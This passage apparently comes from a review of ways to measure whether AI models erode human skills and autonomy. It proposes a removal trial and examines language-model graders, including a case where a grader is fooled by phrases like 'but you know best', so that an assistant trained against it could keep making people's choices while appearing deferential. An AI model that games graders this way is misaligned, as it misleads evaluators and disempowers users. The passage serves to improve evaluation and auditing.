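None of these studies took an assistant away and measured what people could still do without it, as a removal test requires. The one-month follow-up comes closest, but it shows only that an opinion lasted, not whether anyone kept or lost a skill.

A suitable trial would first test everyone unaided. The researchers would then give the assistant to a randomly chosen group, take it away after some months, and test everyone unaided again. They would have to compare the group's final scores with those of people who never had the assistant, not with the group's own scores while using it.

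The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose people who never used the assistant judge a case correctly 70% of the time, and people who used it and then lost access to it do so 65% of the time. If each person judges one case, the researchers need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each person many cases would reduce that number. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla kept more than 3,000 people in an experiment for eight weeks, so a trial of this size is realistic, but it might have to run longer because some skills may take years to fade.

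Such a trial could also show whether a benchmark predicts anything about people. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials in education, based on their test of whether an assistant encourages learning. Researchers could give some students an assistant that scores well on the test and other students one that scores badly, then have both groups sit the same exam without an assistant. If the groups' results were no different, the benchmark would be measuring a style of reply rather than an effect on learning.

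### Graders and how to please them

Most of these scores depend on a language model's judgement. To check o3's grading, Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 online workers to assess 900 replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, o3 scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while a typical worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others. Four language models agreed with each other more closely, at 0.72 to 0.80.

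This makes o3 a better grader than a single online worker, but it doesn't show that o3 is right. The models may agree partly because they interpret the grading rules the same way or miss the same problems. When o3 and the workers disagreed, the researchers tended to agree with o3, but they had also written the grading rules. They recommend recruiting experts such as teachers, who could judge more reliably whether a reply helps a student learn.

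A grader's classification can also depend on wording that makes no difference to the user. While reviewing one of their graders, Sharma and colleagues found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but that the grader classified differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer who trained an assistant against this grader could end up with one that still scripts people's break-ups but adds a reminder that the choice is theirs. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to use their scores as a training target.

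Ordinary training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. They then selected the replies rated highest by a preference model, which predicts what people will like and which developers use to train assistants. This made little difference to how often the selected reply was disempowering.

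Measurements of people are harder to game than measurements of text, because to score well the assistant has to change what somebody believes or can do. An auditor could combine the two with little effort by deleting phrases like "but you know best" from a sample of replies and grading them again. If the grades fall, the auditor can show the two versions to different users and check whether the phrase makes them more likely to decide for themselves.
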